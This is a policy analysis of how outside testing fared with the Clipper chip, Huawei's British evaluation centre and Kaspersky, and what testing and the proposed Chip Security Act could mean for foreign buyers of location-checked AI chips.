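Outside testing helped Huawei keep its British customers for most of a decade. It did not create a market for the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It also did not stop Washington from banning the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. The testers in all three cases were competent and saw code or designs that the public could not, but they did not always examine what worried buyers.

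### The Clipper chip

The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 to protect phone calls and other communications. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, designed the chip's secret encryption algorithm, Skipjack. Each chip also sent a copy of the call's key, encrypted with a second key that the government split between two agencies. With legal authority, investigators could combine the two halves and listen to the call.

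Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that Clipper came with an export incentive. American companies could rarely get a licence to export strong encryption, but they could freely export products containing Clipper. Supporters of location checks on AI chips similarly argue today that building in the checks could make the chips easier to export.

Outside cryptographers could not judge Skipjack because the NSA kept it secret. The US standards agency, NIST, therefore invited 11 experts to examine it, on condition that they obtained security clearances and reported publicly without revealing how it worked. Six declined, and the other five published their results in July 1993. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) report in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that Skipjack's designer explained every feature and the reason for it, and that the reviewers ran tests on an NSA supercomputer.

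But the reviewers had only about five weeks. They acknowledged that an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's own would take many years, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had designed and tested the algorithm. They also ran some tests of their own to check, for example, whether the output looked random and whether certain keys were weak.

The reviewers concluded that nobody was likely to break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years. Its keys were 80 bits long, against 56 bits for DES, the standard cipher of the time, so an attacker would have to try about 17 million (2^24) times as many keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for an attack on Skipjack to become as cheap as an attack on DES was in 1993. The reviewers also saw no significant risk of a shortcut. Later research supported them. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and the best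 attack academics found over the following year broke 31 of its 32 rounds but not the full cipher.

A sceptical buyer could still have questioned the panel's independence. One member worked for AT&T, which was building Clipper into a product, and another for Sandia, a US government laboratory. NSA staff helped to program and run the tests. The bigger limitation was that the report covered only the algorithm. The panel put off judging the rest of the system, partly because the system's designers had not finished the component that would store the government's keys. The finding that the cipher was strong therefore did not help buyers judge whether they could trust the keyholders.

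The best-known flaw was in one of the parts the panel had put off reviewing. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, visited the NSA and left with samples of a card containing a related chip. The agency agreed to let him publish whatever he found. He wanted to know how the chip stopped people from using Skipjack without sending the government its copy of the key.

He found that a chip refused to decrypt a message until it had received a valid packet containing the copied key. But the receiving chip could not check the copied key itself, because it did not know the sender's secret. It checked only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could feed random packets to a chip until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average. The other party's chip would accept that packet, and anyone tapping the line would find no usable key in it.

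Blaze needed only a working sample, time and permission to publish, not classified information. The panel had received a briefing on the packet's structure but did not assess it in its interim report. The flaw threatened the government's access, which was the purpose of the chip, and so weakened the government's reason for promoting it. It did not expose anyone's calls. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that using it was voluntary.

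Few private buyers chose Clipper voluntarily. Blaze says that AT&T was the only company to produce a full product, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000. AT&T had planned to use DES in it but switched to Clipper after the government agreed to buy a significant quantity. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the chip itself cost $16 to $26 and the project ended in 1996.

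Blaze doubts that a sounder design would have saved Clipper. Software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no cost, while Clipper required extra hardware. We therefore can't tell from sales figures how many customers objected to the government's keys and how many to the price. The figures do show that a favourable review by cleared experts was not enough to overcome both objections.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

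Britain tried much deeper testing with Huawei, whose equipment British telecoms operators had used since the early 2000s. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, near Oxford, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and a government agency had the final say on which products they examined. Since 2016 that agency has been the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

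In 2014 the government added an oversight board, with the head of the responsible agency as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young carried out yearly audits to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* records that the fifth audit again found no high- or medium-priority problems.

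The testers had Huawei's source code and could replicate the operators' networks in their laboratory. They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The reports normally went to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei until British operators had protected their networks, as it did in 2019.

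The centre's hardest problem was showing that the source code it read matched the software in the equipment. The testers needed to compile the source themselves and get the equivalent of the software Huawei shipped. But Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools gave different results each time. By early 2019 the centre had managed a repeatable build of only one product, and no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. The board concluded that it could not be confident that the examined source matched the software in British networks.

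*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes some progress. The centre had matched source code to shipped software for eight builds. But Britain's four operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, separated by very large patches. The testers had to examine every version and could not rely on other countries' tests, because they had no evidence that anyone else was using the same code.

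In 2018 the board lowered its assessment, saying it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. It repeated this in 2019 and 2020. It blamed poor engineering, such as old components and basic coding errors. The NCSC did not believe the defects it had found came from interference by the Chinese state.

Huawei (2019) overstated the 2019 findings by presenting them as confirmation that its equipment had no backdoors. The board had explained the likely cause of the flaws that testers found, but had not certified that there was nothing else to find. Examining code also could not have settled whether Chinese law could oblige Huawei to work with the country's intelligence agencies, and IT World Canada pointed out that the board's 2020 report did not address this.

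Britain still kept buying from Huawei. In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance, the government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network but allowed it up to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to the masts. The testing supported this decision despite its poor results, because the NCSC thought it understood the defects in the equipment fairly well and could tell the company what to fix in an emergency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Britain's confidence also gave political cover to other European governments that were undecided about Huawei.

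Six months later the UK government reversed its decision. *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government said it was responding to a change in American sanctions. In May 2020 the United States had extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology, which covered almost any advanced processor.

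The NCSC considered two options for Huawei. It could redesign its products around other companies' processors, but that would be risky given its engineering record, and the US government could easily block this too. Or it could develop chips and manufacturing tools without American technology, which would normally take decades. Either way, the British testers would have to start again with unfamiliar products, and the NCSC warned that gaining confidence in them "may be impossible".

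The sanctions also affected the laboratory directly, because HCSEC belonged to Huawei UK, which was on an American trade blacklist. Huawei might have been unable to send it equipment, designs or compiled software to examine, so the NCSC worked with Huawei to move the centre into a separate company. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) confirms the transfer. Testing continued, and the board still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

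The testers' findings had hardly changed between January and July 2020, so they cannot explain the reversal. Sanctions are a much better explanation, though probably not a complete one. The Council on Foreign Relations also pointed to the pandemic and the crackdown on Hong Kong. Britain had fewer substitutes for Huawei in full-fibre broadband, so it gave operators up to two more years to stop buying from the company, because it did not want them to depend on a single supplier.

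### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky offered to open its code to outside review only after it had begun to lose customers. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security banned its products from federal agencies over alleged ties with Russian intelligence, and the retailer Best Buy stopped selling them. As Fortune (2017) reported, the company responded that October by promising an independent review of its source code and three "transparency centres" where outsiders could examine it.

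It then also moved some of its operations. Fortune (2018) described a plan to store customers' data in Switzerland, where an independent organisation would supervise and log all access to it. Kaspersky's *Five years of transparency* says that the first centre opened in Zurich in November 2018 and that eight more followed, including ones in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur.

On its page about the centres, Kaspersky invites government experts and business customers to review its source code, software updates and threat detection rules, and says it may admit academics and journalists in the future. Visitors can read the material but not change it, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers*. A few visiting engineers can check a specific concern, but they cannot do nearly as much as the 40 people who examined Huawei's products for the British over ten years in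 their own laboratory. The centres also publish no equivalent of the HCSEC board's annual report, so a company that has not visited learns little from those that have.

Most customers outside the United States seem to have stayed at first. By Kaspersky's own account, its worldwide revenue grew by about 4% in 2018, to around $726 million, while its North American sales fell by about a quarter. The growth does not show that the centres helped keep customers, because the first one opened only in November. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency advised people to replace Kaspersky's products. It was concerned that the Russian state could force the company to carry out an attack, or use the company to attack others without its knowledge. The agency did not cite a flaw in the code.

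American officials reasoned in much the same way. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) traces the case to a Justice Department referral in August 2021. The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled the case, issued a first decision in October 2023. Kaspersky challenged it and proposed safeguards, which the department considered before banning the company's software for American customers in June 2024.

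Antivirus software runs in the core of the operating system and can reach everything on the computer. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) explains that the department believed this gave certain Kaspersky employees access that the Russian government could exploit. BIS also feared that the company could install malicious software or deliberately hold back updates. Better Regulation's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products* notes that the proposed checks for malicious code did not satisfy BIS, because Kaspersky could still pass information about users' devices to attackers.

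Even if Kaspersky had shown BIS perfectly clean code, BIS would still have worried about the next update. Best Buy's 2017 decision to stop selling Kaspersky's software is closer to evidence of buyers leaving than the ban is, because the ban gave American customers no choice, while Best Buy could still legally sell the software.

A foreign regulator could apply most of this reasoning to Nvidia. Nvidia's firmware controls the chip, the company issues the updates, and American courts and agencies can give it orders. A GPU's owner is better protected than an antivirus customer, because the owner can keep the machine off the internet and decide when to install new firmware. But testing the current firmware would not show the regulator whether later updates would be safe.

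### What testing can settle for AI chips

Buyers distrusted Clipper's keyholders and worried about the Russian state's hold over Kaspersky, and code review reveals little about either. Testing was most useful in Britain, where buyers' questions included how many dangerous flaws Huawei's equipment contained and whether operators could manage them. AI chips raise both kinds of question. Testing cannot establish what Washington will demand of Nvidia in 2029, but a laboratory can establish whether the location software collects more than location data, whether today's firmware accepts a remote command to stop, and how hard it would be to extract the chip's key.

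These histories probably make testing look worse than it is, because products that pass their tests and sell normally rarely get written about. Banks routinely buy payment card chips from foreign companies after a laboratory has evaluated the chips. But banks mostly worry about criminals, and so do the card makers. Testing is less likely to reassure a buyer who suspects the maker or its government.

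Substitutes were easier to find in the earlier cases. Free software could replace Clipper, and Windows comes with its own antivirus program. A company that distrusts Nvidia in 2026 has far fewer alternatives because Huawei makes so few chips. Nvidia will therefore lose fewer orders over unanswered worries than AT&T did in the 1990s. Testing matters more for buyers who can already switch, such as those who mainly run finished models, and it will matter more generally once rivals can supply more chips.

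The government's role also differed in each case. With Clipper, the US government designed the product, chose the reviewers, bought the phones and planned to hold the keys. It again wants the feature in AI chips, so a panel chosen by NIST would do little to reassure a Brazilian bank or a Malaysian ministry. Such buyers have a specific reason to doubt NIST, which in 2006 approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, and withdrew its support after documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into it.

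In Britain, the testers worked for the buyer's side, which makes HCSEC the best model for foreign buyers, though an expensive one to copy. The centre kept close to 40 staff, but few people had the skills and could also get security clearance, and the board expected hiring to be difficult. Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam would spend less by sharing one laboratory than by building three.

Updates affect how long a test stays useful. Clipper's algorithm was built into the chip, so the panel's findings stayed true for as long as anyone used it. Antivirus companies send out new detection rules many times a day, and no laboratory could examine them all in time. GPU firmware is closer to the software in Huawei's base stations. It changes often enough to make an old test unreliable but slowly enough for a well-organised laboratory to examine each release.

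### Three kinds of security test

The Open Compute Project, a non-profit organisation through which data centre companies share hardware designs, runs the scheme that best fits AI chips. It launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (SAFE) in October 2023 with the support of Microsoft and Google. Large cloud companies had each been auditing the same devices, and manufacturers had been paying for much of the duplicated work. Under SAFE, one review can serve everyone:

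1. The project approves a list of security firms.
2. The manufacturer hires one of them and gives it the firmware's source code.
3. The firm looks for weaknesses within a published scope and reports them privately, and the manufacturer fixes what it can.
4. The firm signs a short public report that contains the fingerprint of the firmware it examined and lists the weaknesses that remain.
5. The buyer compares that fingerprint with the one its own device reports through attestation.

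The fifth step does part of what the British struggled to do with Huawei. It lets a buyer in Johor confirm, without seeing the source code, that the firmware on its chip is the version the firm examined. For a closed GPU, this is better than relying on Nvidia's word, provided the firm itself confirmed that the source code produces the fingerprinted file.

SAFE reviewers normally assume the manufacturer is honest and look for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit. A foreign buyer also wants to know what the manufacturer itself can do. The review could cover this if its scope included specific tasks, such as listing every command that reaches the chip from outside, identifying which of them can slow or stop it, and recording all the data that the location check sends. Public findings from a firm with a reputation to lose would be better evidence than Nvidia's blog post about kill switches.

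Common Criteria, an older and more formal system, is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Governments use it when they buy smart cards, network equipment and operating systems. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which states what the product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory tests these claims, and a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The authorities publish the certificate, a summary report and usually the security target.

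More than 30 countries recognise each other's certificates, including the United States, Japan, India, Singapore and Malaysia. Nvidia could therefore have a chip evaluated in Singapore and use the result elsewhere. But the countries generally recognise certificates only at the lower levels of scrutiny, unless they have agreed on common requirements for that type of product. China does not belong to the arrangement.

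A certificate covers only the claims in the security target. If Nvidia did not claim that nobody can disable the chip remotely, the laboratory would not check whether anyone could. Buyers' governments could avoid this by writing the requirements themselves, in a document the standard calls a protection profile. A profile for location checks might require that the chip send only a signature and its identity, that no outsider be able to disable it, and that its key survive a defined level of physical attack, which would interest Washington as much as the buyers.

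In 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys, even though the chips had passed Common Criteria evaluations at high levels. Estonia used the chips in its national identity cards and had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 cards. As with Clipper, outsiders who were free to publish found a flaw that the official reviewers had missed. A testing scheme for AI chips would be stronger if independent researchers could buy the chips, attack the location check and publish their results after giving Nvidia time to fix the problem.

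The third option is a laboratory chosen by the buyer's own state. HCSEC was one version of this, and India has a newer one. Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code to government laboratories for testing before sale. Such a test would do the most to reassure the state that ran it. Nvidia would have reason to resist, because its source code could leak from each additional laboratory that holds it.

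A national laboratory would also depend on American permission. US export controls cover technical information as well as chips, so sending GPU design files or firmware source code to a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur might require a licence that the US government could later withdraw. This would repeat what happened at Banbury, where a third country's rules interfered with the British inspection of a Chinese company. Congress could prevent the problem by exempting security reviews of required features from licensing. The exemption would carry little risk, since the location code reveals almost nothing about how to build a faster chip.

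### The test for H200 sales to China

One American rule already requires independent testing of AI chips, but for a different purpose. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, on conditions that included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States before export. Reuters reported that the laboratory would confirm the chips' technical AI capabilities.

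The testing condition makes sense because the rule admits only chips with total processing performance, the export rules' measure of calculating speed, below 21,000 and a memory-reading speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The test gives BIS evidence from someone other than the seller that the chips are what the licence application claims.

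That is useful to export officials. But a performance test does not involve reading firmware, looking for a remote switch or checking what data leaves the chip. A Chinese company could receive an H200 that had passed and know no more about the backdoors its regulator had asked about. Even if the laboratory also ran some security checks, it would run them to answer the licensing agency's questions.

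The arrangement may even have made Chinese buyers more suspicious. The chips are made in Taiwan, so testing them meant sending them through the United States, where they also became subject to a 25% tariff. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing surveillance tools in it. Nothing suggests that anyone has done this to an H200, but a cautious buyer would rather have its chips tested after they arrive, by a laboratory it trusts.

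The two kinds of test are easy to confuse because both involve an independent laboratory. If Congress or BIS wants to claim that testing protects foreign customers, it will have to write a separate requirement that testing protect them and that they receive a copy of the results.

### Payment, publication and updates

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the laboratory | What becomes public | After a firmware update |
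|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, from an approved list | Short report with the firmware's fingerprint | New version needs a new report |
| Common Criteria | Usually the manufacturer | Usually the manufacturer, from licensed laboratories | Certificate, summary report and usually the security target | Authority accepts small changes on paper, and large ones need a new evaluation |
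| Buyer's state laboratory (HCSEC) | Manufacturer | Buyer's government | Annual report by the oversight board | Laboratory examines new versions as capacity allows |
| H200 condition | Exporter, in practice | Exporter, from independent laboratories in the US | No public report needed | Test takes place before export, so it misses later updates |

The manufacturer pays for testing in nearly every case, but the results can still be credible. Huawei owned HCSEC, the British testing centre, and still received some of the most damaging public reports any equipment maker has faced. HCSEC stayed independent because the government controlled the choice of products, the staff clearances and the published conclusions. Under SAFE and Common Criteria, the manufacturer chooses the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to please it. Nvidia could largely avoid this problem by letting a group of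 customers or foreign governments choose the laboratory from the approved list and sending them the full report.

Outside testing would add little to the price of a chip. A laboratory of 40 people would cost $10 million a year, assuming $250,000 a person. Spread over Nvidia's expected output for 2026, that would add less than $2 to the price of each AI chip. Ten laboratories would add about $17 to a chip that sells for around $40,000. Nvidia would probably mind the delay and the exposure of its code more than the money.

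The delay depends on how much code changes with each update. If Nvidia issued new firmware every 13 weeks and a laboratory needed six weeks to examine it, a buyer that installed every release immediately would be running untested firmware 46% of the time. A buyer that waited for the report would avoid this, but would go without the latest security fixes for six weeks each time. If the laboratory had to examine only the changes and could do it in one week, the 46% would fall to 8%.

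Emergency fixes need testing too. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. An owner should be able to install an urgent fix at once and still pass the location check for a set period while the laboratory tests it. If the laboratory finds a problem, the owner needs the right to go back to the previous release.

Nvidia could shorten most of these delays by giving the laboratory each release before customers get it. It could also keep the location-check code separate from the rest of the firmware, so that updates to power management or memory would not affect the part that matters most to a suspicious buyer. The laboratory would then need to re-examine that small program only when its fingerprint changed, which might happen once in several years.

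## Which chips and which buyers the rules cover

The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act defines which chips need a check, which kinds of check count and who may have to report a failure. Those definitions determine how many honest companies have a reason to look for another supplier. The act would not give foreign buyers independent testing.

### The bill's path into the defence package

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42 to 0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House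 After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Both describe bipartisan support.

Senators then put the bill into their version of the annual defence package, along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, and the package still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature.

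The defence package has passed every year for half a century, so the bill's chances are good. The White House is the main uncertainty. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the package. By mid-November 2026 Donald Trump had not endorsed the three bills, though his staff had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

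### From the 2025 text to the June 2026 text

The best public guide to the final wording is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defence bill on 28 June. The table compares it with Cotton's original.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered chips | Chips and computers above the export-control thresholds | The same, but only those for data centres |
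| Required check | Location verification, with no list of methods | Inspections, company statements, timing checks or another method that Commerce accepts |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reporting | Licence holders report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report whenever a check fails to rule out diversion |
| Further safeguards | Commerce must require any that it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
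| Kill switches | No clause | Nothing directs Commerce to require one |
| Waiver | None | Possible if foreign chips become a serious rival |

Both texts identify the chips by export classification, the code that Commerce assigns to each type of controlled product. Code 3A090 covers powerful chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Codes ending in ".z" cover products that another code already controls but that also meet the AI threshold. Cotton's bill listed 3A001.z and 4A003.z. Huizenga's amendment instead lists 5A002.z and related ".z" codes. 5A002.z covers AI chips that exporters classify by their encryption functions.

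The main 3A090 threshold is a total processing performance of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just above it at about 5,000, so the bill would cover some six-year-old chips. Huizenga's amendment exempts central processors, most network switch chips and anything that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres. A company buying gaming cards would therefore have no new duties.

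Much of the softening dates from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July replacement text that introduced the list of methods, the one-year deadline and the kill-switch clause. The March 2026 committee version kept the same basic structure. Asianet Newsable relayed a summary that mentions location verification, a duty to report credible information about diversion, and a study of further safeguards. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback.

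The listed methods include alternatives to a timing check. Inspectors can count chips at the approved site, or a company can periodically state that it still has all of them. The statement must normally come from a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, that controls, operates, repairs and disposes of the chips. Commerce may also accept statements from other companies it considers reliable, but the conditions that follow mention only American companies. A Malaysian cloud provider therefore could not tell whether Commerce would ever accept its statement.

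The amendment also requires a narrower check than Cotton's bill did. Cotton wanted to verify where a chip was, while Huizenga's text requires checking whether someone has diverted it to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. A buyer could comply by proving only that its chips are not in China or another such country. Commerce must also explain how the rules would apply in countries with strict data protection laws, and it may vary the required method by region and by company.

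The main duty applies when a chip is exported, or when it later changes hands abroad. Companies with chips already installed would have nothing new to do unless they sold or moved them. This also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

If Trump signed the June text on 20 December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report on possible methods by mid-July 2027, proposed rules by mid-September and final rules by 20 December. Foreign buyers would have most of a year to comment or look at other suppliers. Commerce would also have to reassess the methods by December 2028 and then every year until December 2031. It could impose stronger requirements up to two years after an assessment, so they could arrive as late as the end of 2033.

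### What the bill would leave to Commerce

The bill's kill-switch clause does not ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. Both the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment state only that nothing in them directs the Secretary of Commerce to require features that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The June text also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, and Commerce already has broad power to attach conditions to export licences.

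The stronger safeguards that Commerce may require later create a similar doubt. Cotton's bill told Commerce to study ways of checking a chip's workload and changing how illicitly acquired chips function, which could include disabling them. Huizenga's amendment drops both subjects but still lets Commerce study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A court might read the kill-switch clause as a limit on what Commerce could require, since that was clearly its purpose, but a foreign buyer would rather not depend on that reading. Congress could remove the doubt by writing that the Secretary "shall not" require remote disablement, under this law or as a licence condition.

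The bill would also let Commerce collect more data than the Center suggests. The Center argues that location data stays with companies, which notify the authorities only if they find evidence of diversion or tampering. But Cotton's bill and Huizenga's amendment both allow Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user. Under the June text, Commerce could demand this information from anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, physical security or distribution. Commerce could choose to collect little of it at first and collect more later without a new law.

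The change in the reporting duty could affect honest owners more. Under Cotton's bill, a licence holder would report only credible information that something was wrong. Under the June text, Commerce could require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, even if the chip is merely offline. In the earlier example of a country with 100,000 covered chips, 4,850 honestly held chips do not respond in a given month. Commerce would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, and if it allowed three months, only 970 honestly held chips would still need reports.

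To address the risk that buyers will switch suppliers, Congress's June text requires Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year and allows it to waive any requirement under strict conditions. Commerce must find that the requirement unduly burdens American competitiveness and conflicts with national security, and that its export-control powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that escape the requirement. It must also give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft was more explicit that export controls come first, requiring Commerce to extend American export rules to foreign-made chips before it could waive anything.

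Commerce would have to try restricting the rival supplier before it relaxed the requirement. Huawei's output is so small that Commerce could hardly justify a waiver in 2027. By the time foreign chips were plentiful enough to justify one, many buyers would already have switched. Commerce could act earlier by using its power to vary the method, for example by accepting a company statement where a timing check was causing American sellers to lose orders.

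### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster acknowledged that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

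Foster has an interest in the outcome, but Nvidia's public conduct makes his account plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The June text requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Since Nvidia now requires neoclouds abroad to use its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, it would struggle to argue that no technique was feasible.

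The industry's objection was stronger as a warning about scale. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center calls this a trap, because nobody can validate a system worldwide without deploying it. Both have a point. The demonstration on Nvidia's H100 showed that a chip can answer a timing check, but no published test has shown that a worldwide network can reliably distinguish a chip in Hanoi from one in Guangxi. Commerce could first require timing checks in Singapore and Johor, where distance from China makes location easier to verify, and use inspections elsewhere until it had results.

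The associations also objected that many data centres have no internet connection. The Center replied that such sites could use inspections or company statements. That answers the legal objection, but a foreign bank or ministry that keeps its computers offline for security would probably have to accept inspections, which are more intrusive than a timing check.

Advocates of the bill have different priorities. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from a lobbying group linked to a hawkish Washington think tank, urged House members to support the bill as a national security measure. The Center also hopes for wider export markets, which the bill does not guarantee. Commerce's reports to Congress would include any recommendations for more flexible export controls, but it would not have to relax a licence rule for a buyer that passes the checks.

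### Other American rules on location and use

In autumn 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to foreign data centres. Data centres that pass vetting can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return they disclose their customers and security arrangements and accept on-site reviews by American officials. Companies apply voluntarily, and those that dislike the conditions can keep seeking individual licences.

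The diffusion rule of January 2025 went further. It exempted 18 countries from most limits, continued to block China and other arms-embargoed countries, and put all other countries in a middle group. According to Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a company in the middle group could get "national validated end-user" status, which allowed larger purchases, only if it could verify that its chips had not left the intended country. BIS named timing checks as one possible way to verify this. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody learned how buyers would have responded to the location condition.

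The rule also let each company in the middle group import up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without a licence. Burga expected smugglers to exploit this with shell companies, which they can set up online for a few thousand dollars. He proposed cutting the allowance to 200 chips in the riskier countries and keeping the full 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. A chip could earn the certificate through location verification or features that limit its usefulness in forbidden places.

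Burga's plan gives buyers more access to chips that have security features, as the Center hopes the Chip Security Act will. A Thai company could buy ordinary chips in small numbers or certified chips in larger numbers. But some certified chips might include a run licence, so a company that feared a shutdown would want the certificate to list its chips' security features. BIS could also revoke a certificate, which would leave the company unsure about its next order.

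The Commerce Department announced its latest restrictions on 17 November 2026, and BIS issued the detailed rule two days later. The Standard reported that Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business". The rule covers chip rentals that location checks can't detect, but only through the suppliers' licences. For example, if a Chinese company rents chips in Johor, a timing check would place the chips in Johor and clear them. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over the renting itself.

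A cloud company in Johor could soon need an export licence under the November rule, a location check under the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool. These would require some of the same information, so by accepting one set of evidence for all three, BIS could reduce the buyer's costs without weakening any of the checks.

### Four ways to narrow a requirement

Lawmakers can limit the rules by the power of the chip, the country, the size of the purchase or the type of buyer.

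| Limit | Buyers spared | Diversion missed | How foreign buyers may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Those who need only older or weaker chips | Bulk purchases just below the threshold | As fairly neutral, because it names no country |
| Destination | Everyone outside the listed countries | Chips that smugglers route through other countries | As an accusation against the listed countries |
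| Size of purchase | Universities, start-ups and small firms | Large orders split among shell companies | As reasonable, if small buyers can prove who owns them |
| Type of buyer | Vetted or American-owned companies | Diversion by insiders at trusted companies | As favouritism, if nationality decides |

Congress could raise the performance threshold from 4,800 to 21,000, the limit below which BIS already considers licences for sales to China. This would exempt all buyers of the older H100 and H200, which are rated at about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip rated at about 36,000, would still be covered. The checks would then apply mainly to the generations that Nvidia's attestation service covered when the service launched.

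Smugglers would then buy H200s, but they would need about 2.3 of them to match the computing power of one B200, along with more electricity and networking. The exemption would therefore slow a Chinese laboratory but not stop it. Exempting H200s would weaken security less than it might seem to, because BIS has been willing to license them for China anyway. If Congress ended those sales, a lower threshold would make more sense.

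Manufacturers can also design chips to fall just below a threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a total processing performance of 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400. A fixed threshold covers more buyers each year, because ordinary chips keep improving. The exemption for chips not marketed for data centres leaves a gap, because Chinese workshops have rebuilt Nvidia's gaming cards for use in servers.

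Limiting the requirement by destination can spare far more buyers. As an invented example, suppose manufacturers export a million covered chips a year. Five high-risk countries receive 100,000 of them, and smugglers divert 20%. The other 900,000 go elsewhere, and smugglers divert 0.5%. A requirement in the five countries alone would spare 90% of exported chips and still cover about 82% of diversion. But if smugglers moved half of their business out of the five countries, the requirement would cover only about 41%. Shell companies can move more easily than data centres, so the list of countries would need frequent changes.

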